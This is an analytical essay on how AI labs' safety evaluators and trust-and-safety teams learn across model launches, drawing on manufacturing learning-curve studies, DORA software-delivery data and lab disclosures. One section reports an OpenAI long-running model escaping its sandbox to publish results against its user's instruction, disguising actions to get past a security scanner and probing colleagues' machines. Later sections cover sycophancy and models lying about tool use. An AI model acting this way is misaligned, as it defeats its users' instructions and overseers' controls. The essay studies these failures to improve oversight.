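|---|---|---|
| Older to newer generations | 1.40 (0.55) | First year: 2.95 (1.22); later: 0.50 (0.84) |
| Newer to older generations | −2.67 (0.79) | Set to 0 |
| Other products to the main product | 0.59 (1.72) | Set to 0 |
| Main product to other products | −0.13 (0.30) | Set to 0 |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors. Taken literally, a share of 2.95 means that making one old unit taught the plant about three times as much about the new generation as making one new unit did. That is hard to believe, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 5.3, which includes both full transfer (a share of 1) and Benkard's 0.70. The better supported conclusion is that experience with old generations helped a good deal in the first year, when the plant had made very few new units. After that,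 there was no detectable benefit.

The evidence about unrelated products is weaker than "no significant transfer" suggests. The estimated range for transfer from the other products to the main one includes both no transfer and full transfer, although the data do rule out full transfer from the main product to the others. The estimates also depend on an assumption about how to combine experience with each product, because the researchers had to infer transfer from the output of the whole plant.

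Managers gave a plausible account of how the knowledge moved. They said engineers who had worked on early generations reconfigured the testing equipment to run faster and handle several generations. However, the researchers looked for a separate jump in productivity after new testing equipment arrived and did not find one. Newer products did little for older ones, which the managers attributed to the company concentrating its engineering effort on new generations. It did so partly because changing an old product meant notifying customers and getting their approval.

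In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a study of chip factories, Hatch and Mowery found that fixing early faults in new processes drew scarce engineers away from existing ones. AI labs have a similar reason to neglect older models, because their best evaluators may work on the new model during a launch while most of the public is still using the old one.

Hatch and Mowery also found that some knowledge is lost when a new process moves from development to a factory, because engineers learned it in a different environment. Companies did better when the development site and the factory were close together and had the same equipment. For an AI lab, this suggests that evaluators' experience will carry over better if the sandbox resembles the systems where people will use the model.

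### Memory chips

Each generation of memory chips is short-lived, and its makers have to learn a great deal early on. Up to 90 percent of a new chip's early output can be defective, but with experience a factory may cut that to below 10 percent. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied seven generations of dynamic random access memory, the main working memory in computers, using quarterly data on 32 companies from 1974 to 1992.

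The average learning rate was about 20 percent, the same as Wright's. The researchers then asked whether experience with one generation lowered the cost of the next.

| New chip | Previous chip | Estimated spillover share |
|---|---|---|
| 16K | 4K | 36% |
| 16K, 5-volt version | 16K | About 0 |
| 64K | 16K | 31%, but not significantly different from 0 |
| 256K | 64K | 0 |
| 1M | 256K | 13% |
| 4M | 1M | 0 |
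| 16M | 4M | 0 |

Only the 4K and 256K chips gave their makers a meaningful advantage in the next generation, and even then most of the experience did not carry over. Consistent with these estimates, seven companies that had not made earlier memory chips entered the market with the 64K generation, while five established ones left.

Irwin and Klenow found that chipmakers learned more from a rival's current chip than from their own previous one. This held in all seven cases when they added the previous generation to their model, although the gap was small for the 64K. In their main estimates, a manufacturer learned roughly 30 percent as much from each chip another company made as from each of its own. If AI is similar, a lab preparing its first long-running agent might learn more from another lab's agents than from its own chat models. But Irwin and Klenow could not tell how the knowledge travelled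 between companies, and engineers who changed jobs may have carried it.

These estimates also rest on inferred costs, because the companies did not disclose what each chip cost to make. The researchers worked from prices and market shares, using a model of how the companies competed. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of the same industry, estimates less learning after accounting for companies that make several products at once.

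The pattern seems to have been different for EPROMs, another type of memory chip, which keeps its contents when the power is off. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, described learning across generations of these chips as "pervasive" and thought it could explain why Intel stayed ahead in that market for several generations.

So the results conflict even between two kinds of memory chip, and no single spillover share would suit every new AI model. One explanation Irwin and Klenow cite for weak transfer is that much of the improvement in a chip's yield comes from refining its photomasks, the stencils that print the circuit, and each chip needs its own. The electronics plant could reuse much more, including equipment that tested several generations. A lab's saved jailbreaks may be useful for one new model, like the testing equipment, and almost useless for another, like an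 old photomask.

### What a changeover costs

If only a fraction s of the experience stock still counts after a changeover, Wright's formula implies that effort per unit is multiplied by s^b, where b is the formula's exponent.

After allowing for forgetting, Benkard estimated learning rates between 35 and 40 percent. At 37 percent, b is about −0.67. A spillover share of 70 percent then multiplies effort per unit by 0.7^−0.67, or 1.27, and a share of 30 percent multiplies it by 2.23.

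| Spillover share | Rise in effort at a 20% learning rate | Rise in effort at a 37% learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 7% |
| 70% | 12% | 27% |
| 30% | 47% | 123% |
| 10% | 110% | 364% |

The last column is higher because an organization that learned quickly has more to lose. The percentage rise is the same for a company that has made four units as for one that has made 400, but the second company needs far more new units to rebuild its stock of experience. Ignoring forgetting, a lab with twelve launches behind it would need about four launches of the new kind to get back to where it was if 70 percent of its experience carried over, and between eight and nine if 30 percent did.

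It may not get that many launches before the next big change. Suppose every launch is a new generation, and each changeover preserves the same share, s, of a lab's accumulated experience. The experience a lab has just before a launch then levels off at s / (1 − s), which is 2.3 launches' worth at a 70 percent share and 0.4 at a 30 percent share. The second lab, with its 30 percent share, would go into each launch with less than one launch's worth of relevant experience, however long its history.

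This calculation concerns effort, and a lab can respond to a rise in effort by running fewer checks. If the launch date and team size stay the same, a 27 percent rise means evaluators complete about 79 percent of the checks they would otherwise have done, and a 123 percent rise means they complete about 45 percent. Whether that causes harm depends on which checks they drop, and they may not know which ones matter for a kind of model they have never tested.

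The calculation also depends on the new product being no harder than the old one. At the electronics plant, later generations needed fewer simple steps and more steps where a worker had to confirm that the product met a standard. More capable AI models are probably also harder to test. If a new model needs twice as many checks, the whole launch takes about 2.5 times the effort, even at a 70 percent share.

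### OpenAI's long-running model

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI described one such changeover. It had built a general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods, and two months earlier it had announced that the model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI gave a limited group of employees access to the model, monitored it, and saw behavior that its existing tests had not captured.

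One failure happened while the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a significant improvement, and its user had told it to post the results only on the company's internal messaging system. But the contest's instructions were to submit work publicly, and the model followed those. The sandbox should have prevented this, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in it, found one and published the result.

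Earlier models had stopped at the same obstacle. OpenAI soon closed the model's submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Nobody was hurt, and the contest benefited. If the model had published something dangerous, closing the submission would have come too late to keep others from seeing it.

In another case, the model was supposed to solve a problem and noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to retrieve them. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it disguised what it was doing and wrote openly, both to its user and in its reasoning, that this was to get past the scanner.

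Most of OpenAI's controls had judged one action at a time, blocking it or asking the user for approval. A persistent model can take a long series of steps that each look acceptable but together produce something nobody would have approved. After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and made four changes:

- Staff turned the failures they had seen into new tests. OpenAI reports that when the model improved on these tests, it also behaved more safely in use.
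- Researchers found that models became worse at remembering their instructions over long sessions. They trained this model to remember them, and it stayed within its instructions for longer.
- A new monitor reviews the whole session for signs that the model is evading a restriction. It can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.
- Users can inspect long sessions more easily, including what the model did and when the monitor stepped in.

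OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited internal access. By July 20, several weeks later, it had not seen the model seriously circumvent a safeguard again. The first version of the monitor interrupted people more than necessary, and staff were still adjusting it.

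### Lessons from use, and a gap in the tests

OpenAI presents this episode as support for iterative deployment. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer should begin with limited access, watch closely and be able to stop. This reasonably describes what happened. Employees gave the model real work, and the company found failures its tests had missed and fixed at least some of them before more people had access.

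The same facts are also evidence that OpenAI's experience with earlier models had not prepared its tests for this one. Those models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, so nobody needed to test what a model would do if it spent an hour looking for a way around one. Evaluators may learn very little about a persistent model from many launches of models that stop easily. The spillover share seems to have been low for this kind of testing.

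Both readings can be right, because one concerns what OpenAI learned from the new model and the other what it had learned from earlier ones. Only the second bears on whether a long record of launches prepares a lab for an unfamiliar model, and the episode is weak evidence against that claim. It is weak because OpenAI described the failures its tests missed and had little reason to list dangerous behaviour that the same tests had caught. Some experience probably carried over, since staff recognized the behaviour as a problem, were able to pause access, and knew how to turn an incident into a test.

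OpenAI could arguably also have learned some of this before employees used the model. It deliberately built the model to keep trying, so it seems foreseeable, at least in hindsight, that the model might keep trying to get past a security control. The contest incident was found in testing, during what OpenAI calls an internal evaluation. Longer tests, with realistic obstacles and conflicting instructions, might have revealed more of these problems before anyone relied on the model. OpenAI now says that tests should match the length and variety of real sessions, which is close to Hatch and Mowery's advice to give development sites the same equipment as factories.

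In either case, OpenAI learned all of this without a launch, because employees and evaluators found the failures. The episode is therefore better evidence for limited internal use than for public release.

The evidence that the repairs worked is thin. OpenAI gives no failure rates, so "considerably more" could mean that the safeguards went from catching 20 percent of the misbehaviour to 60, or from 60 to 95. OpenAI also tested the safeguards on situations where it had already seen the model misbehave, which is easier than facing new ones. And as OpenAI acknowledges, the model did not necessarily behave the same way in every replay, because its behaviour is partly random and staff could not reconstruct each situation perfectly.

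The severity ratings also deserve some caution. In one case the safeguards missed, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI may be right that little was at stake, but both cases ended harmlessly for reasons unrelated to the new safeguards, so it would be a mistake to count them as successes.

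Several weeks without a serious failure is better evidence, because it comes from real work. Its strength depends on the number of sessions, which OpenAI does not give. If the sessions were independent and the monitor would have noticed any serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent after 100 sessions, or about 0.3 percent after 1,000.

The day after OpenAI published its account, it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It is unclear whether the monitoring OpenAI had built for internal use covered the agents involved. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and that the break-in had added urgency to the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. A company may therefore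 need to work deliberately to apply a lesson from one stage of a model's life to another, even within the same month.

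## Release frequency and time to learn

If each new model generation makes some of a lab's experience obsolete, the lab could release smaller changes more often. Many software companies have done this since the early 2010s, and their record is the best evidence that frequent releases can be safe.

### Frequent releases in ordinary software

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group that has belonged to Google Cloud since 2018, surveys people who build software. In the foreword to its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), Gene Kim, who worked on the original research in 2013, recalls that companies used to deploy only once a year because each deployment could involve hundreds of risky manual steps. The 2013 research suggested that reliability required smaller, far more frequent deployments. By 2015, Amazon was making 136,000 deployments a day.

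Nearly 5,000 people answered DORA's 2025 survey. DORA uses five measures, three of throughput (how much change a team gets through) and two of instability.

| Measure | Definition | Answers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Time from committing code to running it for users | 24% under a day, 15% over a month |
| Deployment frequency | How often the organization releases changes | 16% several times a day, 24% less than monthly |
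| Recovery time | Time to restore service after a failed change | 57% under a day, 15% over a week |
| Change failure rate | Share of changes that degrade the service and need repair | 36% report 8% or less, 38% report over 16% |
| Rework rate | Share of deployments that are unplanned fixes for bugs users met | 27% report 8% or less, 47% report over 16% |

Harvey writes in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics* that speed and stability go together for most teams. DORA's 2025 survey sorted respondents into seven groups, and the two groups that were both fast and stable made up about 40 percent of the sample. DORA calls the trade-off between speed and stability a "myth".

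DORA's survey shows that a team can be both fast and stable, but not that a slow team would become more stable by releasing faster. Fifteen percent of respondents belonged to a group that released slowly and had stable systems, good products and little burnout. DORA cites another group, 7 percent of respondents, as proof that speed without stability is dangerous, but it describes that group as releasing slowly.

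### Why small changes are easier to fix

If a release changes one thing and the service breaks, engineers know where to look, and they can undo the change without losing anything else. If a release contains 20 changes, any of them could be the cause, or any of the 190 possible pairs could be interacting badly. Undoing the release also removes the 19 changes that may have been fine.

Frequent releases also push teams to improve the release process. *What do DevOps people mean when they talk about small batches?* describes a company whose operations team shocked colleagues by proposing monthly releases. People asked whether every month would now be "hell month". The team answered that people can always find an excuse not to automate a painful job that comes up rarely, and that if the automation broke, monthly releases would mean fewer things had changed since the last one.

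DORA's *Working in small batches* recommends pieces of work that take hours or a couple of days, and describes anything that takes more than a week as too big. It also advises against regrouping small pieces before testing or release, because that delays feedback.

This is a good argument about learning as well as repair. A small software change is much closer to an experiment than an acquisition is, because much less changes at once.

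### What the surveys can't show

DORA's data come from people's reports about their own teams, which can be badly wrong. DORA cites a METR study in which AI tools slowed developers down by 19 percent, though the developers believed the tools had made them 20 percent more efficient.

The survey also covers only one point in time, so cause and effect could run the other way. A team whose releases seldom fail can release every day with little risk, while one that has just broken its customers' accounts will probably slow down. Good automated tests could also make a team both faster and more stable, even if neither speed nor stability affects the other.

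The bigger difficulty for an AI lab is that DORA defines a failure as degraded service, such as an outage, that requires a fix. A model can help someone defraud pensioners without degrading the service. The most common answer to DORA's question was a failure rate of 8 to 16 percent. Companies can tolerate that rate because most of them restore service within a day and most customers are no worse off, but it would be unacceptable for failures that help someone make a biological weapon.

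### Faster code and slower review

AI adoption has raised questions about whether speed and stability go together. In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5 percent lower throughput and 7.2 percent more instability. By 2025, when 90 percent of respondents used AI at work, greater adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability.

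DORA looked for evidence that AI adoption reduces the harm that instability does to products or its effect on burnout, and found none. Teams might have had reason to accept more failures if AI also helped fix them quickly. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget (2025) that he wasn't surprised to see speed improve first, because there is always pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

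DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) expects most organizations to have a temporary dip in productivity and a period of instability when they adopt AI. InfoQ (2026) reports that DORA's sample calculator puts the cost of extra downtime at $344,000, but that figure is based on an assumed, not measured, rise in the change failure rate from 5 to 6 percent. Google Cloud says in its summary that testing and approval often become bottlenecks when developers produce code faster.

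Work records provide better evidence for that bottleneck than a survey. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard analysed records of 300 million work events, such as code submissions, from more than 700 companies between 2021 and March 2026. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, companies produced 30 percent more lines of code after introducing AI agents, but the number of releases did not rise significantly. The average time between submitting a change and merging it grew by 49 percent. Reviewers asked for corrections nearly twice as often, and 14 percent more of the workforce took part in reviewing.

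These companies let the queue grow instead of releasing more. That may have been safer, though the study counts releases and not the faults in them. A lab with a fixed launch date is less able to do this.

DORA recommends small batches as a "safety net" against AI-related instability. This is plausible, but the findings it cites are about better products and less friction at work, not fewer failures.

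### Whether a model launch is a small change

Harvey says the five measures also suit teams that build large language models. They can describe how such a team delivers its software, but he warns against comparing very different applications. The case for frequent release depends on each change being small, and AI labs release changes of very different sizes. The judgements in this table are inferences from how such changes work.

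| Change | Can staff tell what caused a problem? | What can they undo? |
|---|---|---|
| Minor update, such as a new threshold for a classifier | Usually, because little else changed | The setting, within minutes |
| New feature, such as letting a model send email | Often, though the fault may be in the feature or in how the model uses it | Access to the feature, but not the emails already sent |
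| New model generation | Seldom from the release alone, because behaviour may have changed almost everywhere | Access to the model, if the company hosts it, but not what people have already done with its help |

DORA's argument applies well to minor updates, which are too small to count as launches, but only partly to features. A new model generation contains months of work that reaches the public all at once, much like the regrouped batches that DORA warns against. Staff can switch back to the old model, but they can't remove the new one's changes one by one until the fault disappears.

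A small change to a model can also have larger effects than its size suggests. Engineers can't read a changed model the way they can read a changed line of code, and a brief round of extra training meant to make a model friendlier might also make it more likely to agree with a deluded user. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, it can't take back even a small change.

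A lab that can't split a model into smaller pieces can still release it in stages, by starting with a few users or holding back the riskiest tools. Software teams go further with what DORA calls dark launching, where they run new code in production before users can see it. In the same way, a lab could run a new model on copies of real requests without sending anyone its answers. This would teach evaluators a good deal about ordinary use but less about attackers, who adjust each attempt based on the previous answer.

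### What the next launch takes away

The strongest argument against frequent launches is that learning takes staff time. After a launch, staff have to investigate the failures, repair the safeguards, write new tests and train colleagues to use them. The people best able to do this are often the ones preparing the next launch.

Suppose a safety team of ten people needs 40 person-weeks to prepare for each launch and another 40 to learn from it afterwards. With a launch every 12 weeks, the team has 120 person-weeks for 80 person-weeks of work. With a launch every six weeks, it has 60. Preparation has a deadline, so it takes 40 of those and leaves 20 for learning. The backlog of follow-up work then grows by 20 person-weeks with every launch.

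The team would look busy and experienced throughout, like the nurses who relied on workarounds. A shortage of time may also explain why the companies in Hayward's study learned less from very recent acquisitions.

The backlog comes from making launches more frequent without making them smaller. If the team launched twice as often but changed half as much each time, and each launch needed half the work, it would have as much slack as before. In practice, evaluators have some work that doesn't shrink with the size of the change, such as rerunning the old jailbreaks and writing a public safety report. Automation can reduce that work, as it did for software teams, though it helps less with interpreting strange results.

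### Time for testing at the labs

The clearest public account of shortened testing is the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. It reported in April 2025 that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models, compared with several months in the past. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some testers were to get less than a week with o3, a reasoning model.

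OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, but OpenAI accepted in its reply that testing had become shorter and disputed only whether it had become worse. Automation can help make up for the shorter time when evaluators already know how to write the tests. It helps less with finding dangers nobody has thought of, which may take weeks of trying things. It also can't do much to shorten the tests that OpenAI's long-running model turned out to need, because a lab that runs a thousand week-long sessions in parallel still has to wait a week for the results and another week to check a fix.

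In 2026 Robinson and OpenAI disagreed about the company's pace more generally. Two counts would be better evidence than either side's statements: the working days evaluators had with the final version of each model, and the follow-up tasks still open when the next launch began.

### When harm grows faster than skill

Even a team that learns from every launch may not keep up if each model can do more damage than the last. The following is an illustration with assumed numbers, not an estimate for any lab. Suppose the chance of a serious incident at each launch falls along Wright's 20 percent curve, while the harm an incident would do grows by 10 percent per launch. Compared with the first launch,

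expected harm at launch n = n^(−0.32) × 1.1^(n−1)

| Launch | Chance of an incident | Harm if it happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 110 | 88 |
| 3 | 70 | 121 | 85 |
| 4 | 64 | 133 | 85 |
| 8 | 51 | 195 | 100 |
| 16 | 41 | 418 | 171 |

Expected harm falls for the first three launches, returns to its starting level by the eighth and reaches about 1.7 times that level at the sixteenth. The team keeps improving, but by less with each launch, while the potential harm keeps growing by 10 percent per launch. Faster learning only delays the rise. At a learning rate of 37 percent, close to Benkard's estimates for Lockheed, expected harm would fall until the seventh launch and return to its starting level at about the twenty-third.

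An advocate of frequent release could reply that the lab should take smaller steps, but these can increase total expected harm even as they reduce it for each launch. Suppose the lab launches twice as often, and harm grows by about 5 percent each time instead of 10. It then reaches the sixteenth launch's level of harm at its thirty-first launch. Because it has had nearly twice the practice, expected harm at that launch is 1.4 times the starting level instead of 1.7. But the lab now makes two launches in the time it used to make one, and their combined expected harm is about 2.7 times the starting level.

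With these numbers, smaller steps are safer overall only if a half-sized change is at least 37 percent less likely to cause an incident than a full-sized one at the same level of practice. That seems achievable for a classifier threshold or a feature that staff can switch off. For a new model generation, it depends on whether adding half as much capability adds roughly half the danger. It may not, because a model that can almost break into a well-protected system may be nearly harmless until the next small step lets it succeed.

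## What evaluation and trust-and-safety teams practise in a launch

Some teams at a lab get much more practice from a launch than others. A trust-and-safety team may handle the same kind of abuse hundreds of times before the next launch. Evaluators run thousands of tests, but they decide only once per model whether it is ready, and it can take a long time to find out whether they were right.

### Policing misuse

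Trust-and-safety staff have to find and stop accounts that break the rules without cutting off everyone else. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. People can't review that many by hand, so presumably software makes most of these decisions and staff handle the unclear cases and the organized groups.

Organized groups are much rarer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024, or about two a month.

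Common abuse is good training material. An investigator sees many versions of the same scheme, so she can learn which details matter. She also quickly sees how people respond to a ban, whether by appealing, opening new accounts or changing their methods. If she bans the wrong person, she can usually reverse the ban.

A reviewer gets almost no practice with rare abuse. Suppose she examines 100 flagged accounts a day, 250 days a year. If one in a hundred involves a particular scam, she sees that scam about once a day. If one in a million involves a serious attempt to make a biological weapon, she can expect to see one every 40 years.

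Investigators need practice because much abuse looks innocent. OpenAI says a meaningful share of it falls in a "gray zone" of requests such as translating a text or modifying code. In one case, OpenAI's models refused to write openly malicious code for a Russian-speaking malware developer, who then asked for harmless-looking pieces and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI's investigators therefore look for patterns in an account's activity over time instead of judging single requests.

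But they often can't see the outcome of the abuse they detect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that abusers seldom stick to one platform and sometimes use several companies' models. Some of the most useful feedback comes from outside the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a lead from WhatsApp started an investigation into a Cambodian scam network. A report by Anthropic also allowed OpenAI to link an influence operation on Anthropic's platform to people OpenAI had banned the year before.

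### How a case becomes a safeguard

Anthropic says its staff detect suspicious activity, investigate it, identify who is responsible if they can, and ban the accounts. They then use what they found to change classifiers, policies and product safeguards.

Anthropic's clearest example is a study of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Staff summarized what each account had done and looked for what the most dangerous accounts had in common. Anthropic then updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users and extended its probes to cover warning signs from the study. This is the kind of deliberate learning that worked in factories, but it covered very few cases. Anthropic banned about 1,700 times as many accounts in the second half of 2025 alone.

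A company's records can also help investigators recognize people they have encountered before. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that investigators noticed an account posting images that had also appeared in an operation from the previous October, but judged the overlap too weak to prove a connection. A less experienced team might have missed the overlap or overestimated its importance, though one case can't show which skills came from practice.

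Some lessons go out of date. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as evidence of a state or another well-resourced group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that this no longer works, because AI lets lone criminals run attacks that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. Investigators who learned the old rule well may now suspect the wrong kind of attacker.

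Abusers also learn how to avoid detection. One scam network asked ChatGPT to remove the long dashes that many people regard as a sign of AI writing. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until they no longer detected it. Those products belonged to other companies, but the same could happen to a lab's classifiers. If so, a saved detection may lose its value faster than aircraft workers lose their skills.

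The cases also come mostly from less restricted models. Anthropic's report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and only one of its misuse cases, which concerned illicit copying, involved the company's Fable or Mythos models. Those models' safeguards may have deterred abusers, or staff may have missed some abuse. Either way, Anthropic's investigators got little practice with abuse of those models.

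### Why a count of bans doesn't measure skill

If practice improves these teams, their published figures might show it. Anthropic reports bans and appeals every six months.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

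Bans rose nearly eightfold. Anthropic's staff may have become better at finding abuse, but the company may also have had more users, or a few spammers may have opened millions of accounts. The figure can include people banned for using Claude from an unsupported country, which is a different problem from fraud. A team that stopped abusers from signing up would report fewer bans while doing a better job.

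The appeals are just as hard to interpret, because a higher success rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it became more willing to correct them. Most banned users never appealed, and some of them may have been innocent.

The number of reports a lab makes about child abuse material may depend little on its current staff. Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026 to NCMEC, the American clearing house for this material. In 12,614 of them, software had matched an upload to the digital fingerprint of a known image. Codification is most effective in cases like this, because once someone has identified an image, the software can recognize copies whoever is on duty. Another 2,018 reports came from a classifier for new material.

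The labs' misuse reports don't supply the missing evidence, because they are collections of cases, and Anthropic chooses its cases for being notable rather than typical. In June 2026 OpenAI found that most posts from two Chinese influence operations had attracted little or no attention. That might be because OpenAI's investigators did good work or because the operators were unskilled.

Better measures would be the share of abuse that a team catches and the time from first misuse to ban. Neither company appears to publish either regularly. Speed matters because, in one case Anthropic describes, criminals went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A team that had cut its response time from a week to a day would still have been too slow to stop them.

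A lab can't use its own bans to calculate what share of scams it catches. It could estimate that share by having colleagues stage 100 scams after each launch, at the same level of difficulty each time, and counting how many the team finds.

Staged tests would also reveal safeguards that have stopped working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback, where roughly 50,000 contractors generated about 133 million exchanges. Practice with alerts would not have helped staff here, because a filter that isn't running doesn't raise any.

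### The update that flattered users

Evaluators get slower feedback. They can run a test thousands of times in an afternoon, but they find out how well it predicted public use only if someone checks after release.

OpenAI's best-documented misjudgement of this kind came in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. The company had plenty of practice by then, having released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

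OpenAI trains its models with reward signals, scores that make some kinds of reply more likely than others. This update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when staff tested them separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

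Before release, staff had four kinds of evidence.

| Check | What it indicated |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Results were generally good |
| Hands-on use by experienced staff | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | They mostly looked for harm by malicious users, and none tracked flattery |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |

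The experienced testers had concerns, but these were mainly about the model's tone and style, and they did not explicitly report flattery. Other staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the launch tests did not yet include their work. OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers than to a few people's unease, mainly because the users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

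The trial was weaker evidence than it looked because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on such ratings. A good score might therefore mean only that the training had worked, and it didn't show that the replies were good for the people who liked them.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, staff could see from early use that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's system prompt. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

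Wide release exposed in three days what the tests had missed, as an advocate of iterative deployment could fairly point out. But the trial had also put the update in front of real users, and OpenAI's own testers had doubts before it launched. The company lacked a test for flattery and a rule that let testers' doubts stop a launch, and it could have had both without exposing the public to the update.

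OpenAI then committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. It also began adding tests for flattery, planned an optional early trial for some releases, and promised to explain the known limitations of even small updates.

These changes fit the idea that organizations investigate failures more than successes, since OpenAI had not added a test for flattery after the earlier updates. But the company published its review within a week of withdrawing the update, too soon to show whether the new process worked.

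### Replaying old conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method that gives evaluators much clearer feedback. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, which works in five steps:

1. Take a real conversation with an older model and cut it off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
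3. Use another model, called a grader, to check the reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and search the replies for new kinds.
4. Use the share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour as a forecast of how common it will be after release.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

The fifth step makes this useful practice because the simulation gives evaluators a list of predictions they can score, whereas a decision to launch gives them one vague result.

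Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method and its results in full in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations across four launches, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying details and left out business customers, conversations with attached files and several other kinds of use.

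They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from producing hateful content to falsely claiming to have finished a task. They judged the forecasts by whether the simulation revealed new kinds of misbehaviour, whether it correctly predicted an increase or decrease in each known kind, and how close the predicted rates were to the real ones.

The researchers compared how well the simulation and OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, predicted whether the real rate of forbidden content would rise or fall. Across nine kinds of forbidden content and three launches, the simulation was right 20 times out of 27 and the existing tests 16 times. When the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 12 times out of 13 and the existing tests seven times.

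The predicted rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much closer than this and others were much further off.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
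| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The second row shows the method's best result. Lying about tools, such as inventing the result of a search, became three times as common, and the simulation predicted this increase almost exactly.

### Where the forecasts failed

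Calculator hacking means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that the simulation would have revealed it before launch. But their forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21.

They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, rather than to changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Engineers may therefore be able to fix much of the problem.

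The error on emotional reliance is more troubling, because encouraging people to depend on a chatbot is closely related to flattering them. The simulation predicted a slight fall, but the real rate rose by a factor of 2.5. Nearly a year after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's new method would have falsely reassured evaluators about a similar problem.

The simulation was also no more accurate overall than simply assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common in the new model as in the last, though it was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds. OpenAI emphasizes the kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the simulation was closer for eight of the 11. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on cases selected because their rates changed, and nobody knows before a launch which cases those will be.

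The researchers registered their original forecasts on March 6, before GPT-5.4's release. They improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts were a fair test of the improved method but came too late to inform the launch. The original forecasts did not significantly outperform either the existing tests or the assumption of no change.

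Publishing these failures is to OpenAI's credit, and the errors are themselves useful feedback. Evaluators now know which forecasts to distrust.

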